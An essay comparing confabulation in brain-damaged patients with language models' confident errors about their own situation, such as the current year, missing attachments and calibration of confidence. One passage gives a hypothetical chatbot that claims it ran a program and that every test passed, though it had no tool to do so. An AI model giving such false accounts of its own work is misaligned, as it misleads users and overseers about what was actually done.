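# Confident errors about their own situation in language models and in confabulating patients

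## Confabulation and errors about one's own situation

Confabulation is a symptom of certain brain injuries and diseases. A person who confabulates makes false statements, typically about their own past or present, without intending to deceive or knowing that the statements are false. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make false statements about their own situation, often just as confidently, and some researchers call these statements confabulations too.

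In the early 2000s, a neighbour found a 61-year-old man collapsed on the pavement. Doctors in London diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, brain damage from a lack of vitamin B1 that often follows years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) reports that the man, called C, said that it was December when it was August, that the year was 1976, and that he was 42.

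In May 2025 a Reddit user asked Google Search whether it was 2025. AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its search results, gave the correct day and month but the wrong year, 2024. Staff at the technology site Android Authority (2025) tried the same question and also got the wrong year.

Both answers mixed information from different times. C also named Margaret Thatcher as Prime Minister and Richard Nixon as President, but Nixon left office in 1974 and Thatcher took office in 1979, so no single year fits everything C believed. In the AI Overview answer, the day and month presumably came from something current, since old training text could not have supplied that day's date, but the year did not.

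### What counts as confabulation

Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, define confabulation as statements or actions "unintentionally incongruous" with a person's history, background, and present and future situation. This includes more than errors about the past, so a hospital patient who says he is at school is confabulating even if he makes no claim about earlier events. Clinicians also use the term disorientation for wrong answers to questions about the current time, place or circumstances, and in a patient like C the two overlap.

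Lying is the easiest to distinguish from confabulation, since a liar knows the truth and wants to hide it. The medical reference work StatPearls includes the phrase "honest lying" for confabulation. A hallucination, in the psychiatric sense, is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Nothing Kopelman quotes from C involves seeing or hearing something that isn't there.

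Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. The philosopher Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, gives two differences. Delusions typically don't fit with the person's other beliefs, while confabulations can, and delusions necessarily resist counterevidence, while confabulations need not. The second difference is probably less useful with patients than in theory. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes confabulating patients as feeling strongly that they are right and strongly resisting correction. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it was 30 years. When asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which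 was also false. The paper calls an invention made to defend an earlier one a secondary confabulation. StatPearls leaves open the possibility that delusions and confabulations lie on one spectrum.

Confabulation also has to be distinguished from ordinary misremembering. Bernecker argues that falsity alone can't do this, because normal memory gets details wrong and a confabulation can be true by luck, as when a patient with no access to his own biography happens to give his correct age. On Bernecker's causal account, a genuine memory depends on the past experience, so if the experience had been different, the memory would be too. A confabulation lacks that dependence. The account seems to fit pure invention better than it fits C, because much of what he said had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, when he had actually done so three decades earlier.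 His memory of the job did depend on the job, but he got the date wrong.

### Provoked and spontaneous forms

Doctors have divided confabulations into types for more than a century. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901 separated spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory, and Kopelman in 1987 introduced the terms most used today, "provoked" and "spontaneous." A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a direct question or memory test, while a spontaneous one comes unprompted. StatPearls gives the examples of a patient who names the wrong man as forty-fourth president of the United States instead of saying "I don't know" (provoked) and a patient who volunteers false information at the dinner table (spontaneous).

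Dalla Barba and La Corte credit the division with separating phenomena that may have different causes in the brain, but they object that many confabulations fit neither term. C's case is hard to classify this way. Kopelman describes it as florid, spontaneous confabulation, yet many of the examples are answers to questions, such as C's claim to have been in hospital for two days when it had been about ten weeks.

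The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider later proposed four types:

- Intrusions are false details that slip into a memory test, for instance when a subject retells a story.
- Momentary confabulations are false remarks in conversation, usually plausible.
- Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality and make no sense.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is a whole syndrome, with amnesia and disorientation, in which patients act on what they say.

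Dalla Barba's patient MB announced that he had to go and buy clothes, and tried to leave his hospital room, saying a taxi was waiting downstairs. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) attributes such behaviour to a failure of reality filtering, his term for the process that marks an activated memory as not belonging to the present.

Bizarre stories made up less than 5% of confabulations in the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review. Most of the rest were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for one particular occasion. One 67-year-old patient explained that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. A listener who doesn't know the facts can't tell from the content that such a story is false, and the same is true of a model's output. For example, the sentence "The current year is 2024"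 was true during 2024 and false afterwards, but it reads the same in both cases.

The clinical types apply only loosely to models. Almost everything a chatbot outputs follows a prompt, so most of its errors resemble provoked confabulation. An assistant that gives an unrequested, false account of its work is closer to spontaneous confabulation. A software agent that books a flight for a date already past would resemble MB even more closely.

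### What a language model has to go on

A patient can judge their situation from a lifetime of memories and the hospital ward they see around them, and a language model can judge its own from its weights and its context.

The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that are set by training. As Pantsar and Fabry (2024) describe in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, the developers' software converts text into tokens (words or pieces of words in numerical form) and then runs vast quantities of them through the model. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The result is a program that continues text in likely ways. Post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers, turns this program into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The weights normally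 stop changing when the developer releases the model.

Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing or almost nothing. The technology magazine Stuff gives 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's flagship. For Anthropic's Claude, it describes two dates. The model's knowledge is most complete and reliable up to the end of January 2026, and its training data end at a later date. Someone who used GPT-5.5 in September 2026 was therefore using weights that held essentially nothing about the previous nine months. The weights also stay the same from one day to the next, so they cannot keep track of the date.

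A language model can get information specific to the current conversation only from its context, which is the text, images and tool results it receives along with the user's question. The context often starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and, in many products, today's date. Tools are outside programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a system for running code, and their results are added to the context as text.

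A model can answer "What year is it?" from a date in its context, a search, or whatever its weights make likely. Without a date or a search, its best answer is a guess based on text that is already old. But a model can still answer wrongly when the correct date is available. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* describes an AI Overview that gave the year as 2024 and cited a Wikipedia article whose first sentence begins with "2025 is the current year". A model may also use its search tool badly or not at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts how the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro shortly after it happened, and one answer began "That didn't happen".

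### Three kinds of error

An error about one's own situation is a false statement about the current date, the speaker's location, state or actions, or the information the speaker has received.

Errors about the date include the AI Overview answer of May 2025 and a more persistent one, in which Google's Gemini 3 still gave the wrong year after its user had supplied the right one. Not every calendar mistake is an error about the model's own situation. Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) reported that in January 2026 AI Overview was again giving wrong answers to a question about the year, this time whether 2027 was next year. One answer, quoted by Futurism, correctly gave the current year as 2026 but put 2028 next and 2027 after it, which is a counting error. Another answer was wrong about the model's situation, because it gave the current year as 2025.

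A language model can be wrong about its own state and actions. For example, a user asks a chatbot that has no tool for running code to test a piece of software, and the chatbot replies that it ran the program and every test passed. The context would normally contain a record of any tool call, so the lack of a record is the evidence against the chatbot's statement.

Missing context produces a different kind of error. A user may ask for a summary of an attached report, forget to attach it, and receive a summary anyway. The same can happen with images. In these cases the model has no wrong fact to correct. It should have said that something was missing, but it was trained to continue text in likely ways, on text containing many requests for a summary followed by one.

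### Calibration, and errors without warning

A wrong date would do little harm if it came with a warning that it might be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove true. Suppose a speaker makes ten statements, each with 90% confidence. If the speaker is well calibrated, about nine of them will be true. If only six are, the speaker is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten statements is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the result, because a speaker who was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time, if the statements were independent.

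Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so it can't show whether any single one is wrong. A speaker who gets six of ten statements right could attach 60% confidence to all ten and be perfectly calibrated, but the listener wouldn't know which four to doubt. To be useful, a warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The disclaimer that Google attached to AI Overviews, "AI responses may include mistakes", doesn't do this because it is the same for every answer. Android Authority also found that it stayed hidden until the reader clicked "Show More".

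A language model that wrongly believes the year is 2024 might say "It may be 2024, but I can't check today's date" or "No, it is 2024." In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should count these two kinds of error separately, because the expressed uncertainty in the first gives the reader a reason to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty differ, but only four had kept them apart in their own work.

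Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions, and rephrased each question that a model got wrong. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models gave a confident wrong answer under every phrasing for 36% of these questions. For another 2%, they expressed some doubt but never gave the right answer. When one of the instructions also invited the models to answer "I don't know", the figures became 4% and 32%. The models' knowledge had not changed, so much of what had looked like fixed, confident error was a response to instructions that asked only for an answer.

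### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" is still the usual name for false output from a language model, but the objection to it is that hallucinating is a fault of perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. They argue that the model makes things up, guided by learned patterns and context, and that "confabulation" describes this better. The only drawbacks they list are that the word is less familiar and less evocative. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal NEJM AI, also prefers "confabulation" and proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in models, a boundary that clinicians haven't settled for patients.

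Smith and colleagues also compare language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right one, and human supervisors to the missing right hemisphere. This is the weakest part of their argument. The patients in the trial by Triviño and colleagues mostly had right-sided damage, but Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain regions in which lesions have accompanied confabulation. Schnider places the critical damage for the behaviourally spontaneous form in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, or regions directly connected with it.

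Meanwhile "confabulation" has acquired technical meanings that contradict one another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. To detect this they sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy

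H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where, in the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings give H = log 2, or about 0.69. Ten answers with one meaning give zero.

Kim and colleagues define confabulation in nearly the opposite way, as a confident error that persists through every rephrasing and every change of sampling settings. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The Oxford researcher Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

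The works discussed here use "confabulation" differently, so their detection rates for it can't be compared. If a model is asked the year ten times in 2025 and answers "2024" every time, the entropy of its answers is zero, just as it would be if they were all correct. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such consistent errors when they come from training data. Kim and colleagues count the answer as a confabulation if no rewording of the question corrects it. The US standards agency NIST would count it whether or not rewording helps, because its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to any false content that a system presents confidently, as well as to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier output. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, reserves the word for fluent, plausible text with subtle inaccuracies, so a flatly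 wrong year may or may not qualify. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses confabulations that people invented when asked questions they couldn't answer, such as a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from an American retirement account.

Another objection to clinical terms is that they describe software in the language of human psychology. An article from United Nations University criticizes "hallucination" for describing a technical flaw this way, and NIST notes that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" for the same reason. NIST's note doesn't extend the objection to "confabulation", but it seems to apply there too. Smith and colleagues hold that "confabulation" implies no consciousness or subjective experience, yet they define it as the production of "a false memory that is not intended to deceive", and a false memory requires someone who remembers.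 It is informative to say that C didn't intend to deceive, because he could have lied, but saying this of a program is much less informative unless one already assumes that the program has intentions. C also believed what he said, and whether anything in a language model counts as a belief is an open question.

Using the term "error about one's own situation" does not commit anyone to an answer. An observer can apply it just by comparing a statement with the calendar, the log of what the program did, or the files the user sent.

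## The hospital patient who believed she was at work

A doctor can find out that a patient's statements are false by checking them against the calendar and the admission records, but this doesn't explain why the patient keeps believing them. Since the 1990s, Armin Schnider and his colleagues in Bern and Geneva have looked for the explanation by studying patients who act on their confabulations.

One of these patients was a retired psychiatrist. An aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) had burst on her anterior communicating artery, a short vessel at the front of the brain. In hospital she believed she was on the staff. Schnider writes that she repeatedly left therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

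She had been a psychiatrist, so her belief was out of date rather than invented. Other patients drew on their own routines. Schnider (2003) describes a dentist who kept leaving the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic, and a tax accountant who walked out to meet the county's financial director. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who packed her suitcase one morning, said goodbye to a nurse and explained that she had to go and feed her little boy. All her children were adults, and she regularly got upset when anyone told her so.

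Plain evidence did little to change such beliefs. One man in Bern thought he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

Nahum, Ptak and colleagues (2010), in *Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis*, give a fuller record of a 38-year-old lawyer with an inflammation of brain regions that support memory and emotion. Schnider, wearing a white coat, interviewed her in her hospital bedroom. She said they were in court and he was a judge. When he showed her his badge, she read out "chief physician" and conceded that he wasn't a judge. She then suggested that he was a colleague who was there to assure the quality of her work. Soon afterwards she was back in the corridor looking for her partners. She had changed her mind about Schnider's job, but she still thought she was at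 work.

These beliefs could also come from recent experience. According to *Reality confusion in spontaneous confabulation* (2005), the case report on the psychiatrist, an intensive five-minute discussion could induce a false reality in her. Her confabulations about people concerned only new acquaintances. If a conversation could have the same effect as decades of practice, unusually strong old memories were probably not the whole problem. Something that normally keeps a person from mistaking a thought for present reality seems to have failed for both old and new thoughts.

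### The same pictures twice

According to Schnider, reality filtering has failed. To measure it, his group needed a task in which people could remember something correctly and still be wrong about whether it belonged to the present. They used a continuous recognition task, in which a person watches a long series of pictures and reports which ones repeat.

In the 1996 version, each run had 120 two-second presentations. Eight pictures appeared six times each and 72 appeared once. At each presentation, the person had to say whether they had already seen that exact picture in this run. The right answer was "yes" for the 40 repetitions and "no" for the 80 first appearances.

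People could solve the first run by familiarity alone, because a picture that seemed familiar had almost certainly appeared a little earlier. The second run, an hour later, used the same pictures but repeated eight different ones. The researchers asked people to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the new one. Every picture was now familiar, so people had to sense whether they had already seen it in the current run or only in the first.

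A short made-up sequence shows the difference:

| Position | First run | Right answer | Second run | Right answer | Answer from familiarity alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | dog | no | lamp | no | yes |
| 2 | key | no | boat | no | yes |
| 3 | boat | no | dog | no | yes |
| 4 | dog | yes | lamp | yes | yes |
| 5 | lamp | no | key | no | yes |
| 6 | key | yes | boat | yes | yes |

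Someone who relied on familiarity alone would get everything right in the first run. In the second they would say "yes" six times, which makes two hits (correctly reported repetitions) and four false positives. The researchers' score is

false positives₂ / hits₂ − false positives₁ / hits₁,

where the small numbers stand for the runs. In the example it comes to 4/2 − 0/2 = 2. It would also be 2 in the full test, where the same strategy would give 80 false positives and 40 hits in the second run. A person who does equally well in both runs scores 0. Dividing by the hits allows for the fact that some people say "yes" more readily than others.

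Healthy people find the second run easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave a version of the task to 19 healthy adults, with the second run straight after the first. The participants correctly rejected 98–99% of first appearances in the first run and 96–97% in the second.

The 1996 study compared 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on their confabulations at least once. These six did about as well as the other ten in the first run (Mann–Whitney U = 22, P = 0.7). One of the six was unavailable for the second run, but the remaining five all scored higher than any of the ten (U = 0, P = 0.002). The ten did about as well as healthy controls (U = 44, P = 0.65).

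It seems unlikely that those ten patients did well only because they had forgotten the first run and so found nothing familiar in the second. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a delayed recognition test for a word list, and the contrast between confabulators and other amnesic patients appeared again in a later experiment with a break of just one minute.

That experiment, which Schnider and Radek Ptak published in 1999, had four runs, with breaks of 1, 5 and 30 minutes between them. *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, Relias Media's summary for clinicians, reports a sample of six confabulators and 12 comparable amnesic patients. Schnider and Ptak wanted to distinguish between two explanations. Confabulators should miss more repetitions than the other patients if they recorded new pictures too faintly, and should produce more false positives with each run if they failed to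 suppress old memories. Both groups missed repetitions to a similar degree, but only the confabulators' false positives rose steeply, and the 30-minute break didn't help them.

The 1996 results also count against the idea that spontaneous confabulation is just a severe form of provoked confabulation. Schnider and colleagues measured the provoked form by counting the false words patients produced when recalling a word list. The woman who packed her suitcase produced none. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury produced 37, yet she knew where she was and what day it was, and she never confabulated in conversation.

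The second-run score needs some care because it also rises when a patient reports fewer repetitions, and this mostly explains the lawyer's high score. She had 28 hits and 16 false positives in the first run, and 13 hits and 19 false positives in the second. Her score was therefore 19/13 − 16/28 = 0.89, well above 0.3, the value that separated confabulators from everyone else in the group's studies. If she had kept her 28 hits, the three extra false positives would have given her a score of only 0.11, which is in the normal range. Nahum and colleagues call her performance somewhat atypical, and mention other patients who became so reluctant in the second run that they answered "no" to everything. The lawyer is therefore a poor example of the increase in false positives, which is well supported across the group.

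### Disorientation and recovery

In *Disorientation in amnesia*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod tested whether difficulty retaining new information explains why amnesic patients lose track of the date and of where they are. They asked 21 severely amnesic patients 20 questions about time, place and circumstances, and compared the answers with performance on the picture task. Schnider reports in his 2003 review that orientation correlated only moderately with the first run, which measures new learning, but highly with the second. So a patient may remember little and still know roughly what is going on, as long as the memories that come up are relevant.

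The patients' recovery supports this. Schnider's group followed eight confabulators over five years. Seven stopped confabulating and regained their orientation, and their performance on the second run returned to normal. No other test of memory or planning tracked the recovery as reliably. Six of the eight remained amnesic, and five of those six lived independently. The lasting amnesia makes general healing of the brain a poor explanation for the recovery. The group was small, but comparing patients with their former selves removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between patients.

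Patients recovered in a few weeks when the damage was confined to the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, but took up to 12 months when it reached the back and the neighbouring basal forebrain. The one patient still confabulating after more than five years had exceptionally extensive damage.

*What does extinction have to do with confabulation?* (Schnider, Nahum and Ptak, 2017) limits the link with reality filtering to behaviourally spontaneous confabulation and disorientation after sudden, localized brain damage. It excludes other forms of confabulation and the confusion seen in degenerative dementia. Actively hallucinating patients with schizophrenia have also failed the task. The contrast with ordinary amnesia may also be less sharp than it appears from the 1996 scores. *The recollection deficit in amnesia* (Ptak, 2026), a conference poster, links amnesic patients' trouble with recollection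 to confusion about the temporal context of what they remember.

### Where and when the filtering happens

Schnider's evidence that the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex is the critical site comes partly from 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months. When he overlaid maps of their brain damage, the overlap was greatest there. In a few patients the damage was instead in a connected region, such as the hypothalamus or a bundle of fibres that runs from the thalamus to the frontal lobe. Healthy people activated the same orbitofrontal area during repeated runs of the task, but in the first run they activated the region around the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories.

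The agreement between lesions and scans is good evidence, because either alone would be easier to doubt. Damage can disrupt fibres passing through an area, and a scan can show activity that the task doesn't need. Later scans of younger people fit the theory less well. In *Get real*, Liverani, Freitas and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 healthy children aged 10 to 13 and found more orbitofrontal activity in the second run than in the first (corrected p = 0.04). But the theory predicts extra activity specifically for first appearances in the second run. The area was more active for first appearances than for repetitions in both runs, and the size of that difference didn't depend on the run (p = 0.95). The children did the task almost perfectly, so perhaps it required little filtering.

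The patients' certainty is harder to explain than their mistakes. Schnider explains it by timing. His group recorded the brain's electrical activity while healthy people did the task. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures diverged about 400–600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the second run, confabulating patients get wrong the pictures shown for the first time in that run. Healthy people's responses to these pictures already differed from their responses to all the others at 200–300 milliseconds, because these pictures didn't produce a negative potential over the front of the head that the others did.

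Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex sorts memories by their relation to the present before a person consciously recognizes their content. If he is right, the thought of her waiting patients already felt current when the psychiatrist became aware of it, so she had no chance to judge whether it was, and any reasoning started from that feeling. This would fit the way the lawyer worked the badge into her belief that she was at work.

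However, the recordings come from healthy people, and Schnider calls his model of what goes wrong in patients hypothetical. An early electrical difference shows only that the brain has begun to respond differently to those pictures. The argument that this difference is a decision about what belongs to the present rests largely on the patients' errors.

### Expecting patients who never come

The psychiatrist repeatedly expected to find her patients and didn't find them. Most people would eventually stop expecting them. Psychologists call this extinction, in which an animal or person learns that a cue no longer predicts the outcome it once did.

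Monkeys with damage to the corresponding part of the orbitofrontal cortex are bad at extinction, meaning that they keep responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. Many cells in the same area fire when an expected reward does not arrive. Schnider hypothesizes that in humans this signal also marks a memory as not belonging to the present.

*Disorientation, confabulation, and extinction capacity* (Nahum, 2009) tested the idea with a guessing game. Patients repeatedly saw the same two faces and predicted which one would have a spider on its nose. After four to six correct choices, the spider failed to appear, meaning it had moved to the other face. The five behaviourally spontaneous confabulators, including the lawyer, learned the spider's position as easily as other amnesic patients did but had significantly more difficulty switching. The lawyer wrongly abandoned the correct face on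 only 11.6% of trials, but she chose the old face again after 65% of the trials on which the spider failed to appear. Across all the patients, difficulty in switching correlated highly with disorientation, and other cognitive measures did not.

The lawyer had no general problem with stopping herself. She showed no particular tendency to repeat responses on a test that required her to withhold some, or on other tests of mental control. The hypothesis is also consistent with results on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Healthy people made more false positives on a very difficult version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

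Still, the absence of an expected spider is quite different from the absence of an expected day's work. Damage to one region could also impair both switching and orientation without either causing the other. The proposal's main advantage is that it explains why some patients try to go to work while many severely amnesic patients, who forget just as much, don't. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this difference, because any patient who forgets each uneventful morning has no reason to give up an old expectation.

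### Failures of searching and checking

Schnider and colleagues found no support for the older idea that patients simply fill gaps in memory. Other researchers place the fault later than Schnider does, in how people search their memories and check what they find. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch distinguishes associative retrieval, in which a cue brings up a memory automatically, from strategic retrieval, in which a person deliberately searches for a memory and verifies the result. On this account, which Asaf Gilboa helped develop, confabulation requires both a wrong memory and a failure to reject it. Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice proposed a related model after studying how healthy people remember.

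The account has experimental support. Moscovitch, Gilboa and their colleagues asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and to recall personal or historical events in response to cue words. Confabulating patients produced more false material than other amnesic patients. Reality filtering doesn't obviously predict this result, since getting the plot of a fairy tale wrong isn't a confusion about the present.

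Nahum and colleagues gave the lawyer the same kind of tests. She had to describe a personal event for each of 12 cue words and a historical event for each of another 12. She answered every time, often vaguely, and never confabulated. When they asked about her more distant past, she commonly said "I don't know." But when they asked why she was in hospital, she said she was working on a legal case. A general problem with checking her memories should have affected more than her beliefs about her present circumstances and what she had recently done.

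One possible reply is that her memory was too poor to supply material for confabulations. Nahum and colleagues respond that she answered most questions, and that a failure to check memories she didn't have couldn't explain her confusion. The second point seems right about the distant past, but it doesn't rule out a checking failure limited to thoughts about the present. Such a failure would be hard to tell apart from a failure of Schnider's reality filtering, except that reality filtering acts before conscious recognition.

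The lawyer was partly aware that her memory was unreliable, but she did not doubt the beliefs about the present that she drew from it. She often cried about her memory and complained that "everything is mixed up in my head", yet she remained sure that the ward staff were her colleagues. Researchers in Geneva later gave 21 patients with equally poor delayed recall a single task that required both reality filtering and checking the precise content of a memory. Only failures of reality filtering correlated with disorientation and separated confabulators from the other patients.

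Part of the disagreement is about which patients count as spontaneous confabulators. Schnider's group requires that a patient has acted on a false belief, while Gilboa's group used a broader definition. Nahum and colleagues suggest that checking may explain what patients say, and that filtering may explain what they take to be real. This is plausible for the lawyer, who was completely wrong about her present situation but said little that was false about her childhood. Schnider makes a similar objection to theories of reality monitoring, arguing that trouble telling real events from imagined ones doesn't by itself explain why someone is certain about where they are now.

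### Motivation

A patient might also prefer being a busy psychiatrist to being a former one with brain damage. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues found that the content of confabulations was more positive than would be expected without a bias, and proposed that motivation skews what amnesic patients recall. This could help explain why a patient holds one false belief rather than another. It is less obvious why a wish would make someone fail a test with drawings of ordinary objects, or why so many of the patients with false beliefs worry about appointments and hungry children. The lawyer's false obligations made her desperate. For about two weeks she was also convinced that her brother was waiting to take her skiing, and she paced the ward in distress because she couldn't find him.

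Liverani and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to test whether positive emotion affects reality filtering. They used 240 photographs, half neutral and half positive, and recorded brain activity while the 19 volunteers did the two runs. If people filter pleasant memories less strictly, they should more often think they have already seen a pleasant picture in the second run when they saw it only in the first.

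The volunteers were slightly slower and less accurate with positive pictures than with neutral ones in both runs. For first appearances in the second run, they were right 96.2% of the time with positive pictures and 96.7% with neutral ones. The electrical sign of filtering appeared for both kinds and did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.127 for the interaction).

This is evidence against a strong effect of pleasantness on the filter, but a test of 19 people who hardly make any errors can't rule out a small one. The experiment also doesn't test Fotopoulou's claim directly. The positive pictures were pleasant to people in general and rather relaxing, whereas patients' confabulations concern their own lives and losses. Motivation could influence which memories come to mind even if it has no effect on the filtering that follows.

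### Temporal consciousness and the hippocampus

Gianfranco Dalla Barba treats confabulation as a disorder of a person's sense of time as well as memory. In his theory, temporal consciousness lets people remember their own past, know where they are in the present and anticipate their own future. People use a different kind, called knowing consciousness, for impersonal facts. Amnesic patients who can't picture anything in their own future may still have sensible ideas about what medicine will achieve in the next ten years.

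In this theory, memory traces contain no information about time, so temporal consciousness has to place them in the past, present or future.

Dalla Barba argues that many confabulations are habits mistaken for one particular occasion because temporal consciousness, which normally picks out unique events, is malfunctioning. The psychiatrist's case fits well, since she had seen patients for years and believed that one was waiting for her now. The theory also explains why patients tend to get their past, present and future wrong together, a pattern Dalla Barba and La Corte report in 20 patients. They also describe MG, who told a radiologist while waiting for his own brain scan that he had come to the hospital with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

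In 2003 Schnider called his own mechanism compatible with this theory, but objected that Dalla Barba had proposed no experiment that could test it and that it doesn't distinguish between the forms of confabulation. Schnider's group did find that reality-confusing patients had trouble telling apart short, overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds, a possible sign of a disturbed sense of time. However, patients with damage to the cerebellum or basal ganglia have similar trouble without confusing reality, and Schnider considers the meaning of the result unclear. The lawyer's case is also a problem for the theory, because she confabulated about yesterday and this afternoon but not about her distant past. Dalla Barba could perhaps answer that the lawyer had lost all memory of her distant past and so had none to distort.

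The two sides disagree more directly about the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte regard it as the basis of temporal consciousness, so they predict that a person who completely loses both hippocampi will lose temporal consciousness and have amnesia without confabulation. They cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none with hippocampal lesions, and another 28 patients with normal hippocampi. They call it "uncontroversial" that patients with complete damage to both hippocampi don't confabulate.

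Schnider rejects this. He writes that such patients often have no hippocampal damage but can have maximal damage, and that even extremely severe amnesia doesn't protect against confabulation. He cites the lawyer, among others. Her scans showed abnormal signal in both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, more marked on the left.

But inflammation on both sides need not destroy both hippocampi completely, and the lawyer could still recognize 28 of 40 repetitions in her first run. She is a strong counterexample to the claim that confabulators have healthy hippocampi, but a weak one to the claim that they need some hippocampal function. Schnider's 2003 review also partly supports Dalla Barba and La Corte. While arguing that confabulation doesn't come from weak storage of new information, Schnider wrote that patients with no measurable storage capacity "do not normally confabulate". He can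 reply that most such patients have an intact orbitofrontal cortex, so their filter still works.

The 107 cases don't show which theory is right either, because damage that destroys both hippocampi usually spares the orbitofrontal cortex, so few patients will have lost all of these regions. Testing the theories would take a patient with posterior orbitofrontal damage and no working hippocampus on either side. Schnider's theory predicts that such a patient could still confuse reality and act on the confusion, whereas Dalla Barba and La Corte's predicts amnesia without confabulation.

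## Questions whose right answer is "I don't know"

The idea that patients make up answers to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, predates all of these theories. In 1932 Van der Horst wrote of "confabulations out of embarrassment" and left open whether patients produced them consciously. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual described confabulations as "recitations of imaginary events to fill gaps in memory". The idea still appears in writing about AI, where Kim and colleagues describe clinical confabulation as a pattern of false narratives that "bridge knowledge gaps".

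The 1996 study by Schnider and colleagues included a 53-year-old woman who invented things only in reply to questions and never acted on them. She didn't know what year it was, and she made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She played down any mention of her bad memory, and her behaviour didn't show whether she believed what she invented.

If patients invent answers because they have none, they should also invent them when there is nothing to remember. Researchers have tested this by asking questions that nobody, or almost nobody, can answer.

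### Princess Lolita and March 13, 1985

In 1977, Mercer and colleagues asked patients very difficult questions and noted which ones they answered with "I don't know". In a second session, they asked those questions again, falsely telling the patients that they had given an answer the first time but the examiner had forgotten to write it down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to give an answer.

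That test relied on the patients not knowing the answers, and it put pressure on them to invent some. Schnider and colleagues avoided both problems by asking about things that don't exist. Their questionnaire mixed 15 ordinary questions, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", with 15 fake ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" On average, 12 healthy people answered 0.8 of the fake questions, ten amnesic patients who didn't confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and five spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The difference between the groups was not significant (P = 0.50). The number of fake questions a patient answered also did not correlate significantly with their false words in the word-list test, the measure of provoked confabulation (ρ = 0.16).

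This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a comparison with only five confabulators could easily miss a real difference, and their average was four times that of the healthy group. But a few patients account for most of that average. Two of the five confabulators answered no fake questions, and the median was one. Three patients answered more than any healthy person did, including the two who had produced the most false words in the word-list test. One of these two was the woman with a head injury who never confabulated in conversation. So some patients may well have a habit of filling gaps, but that habit can't be what spontaneous confabulators have in common.

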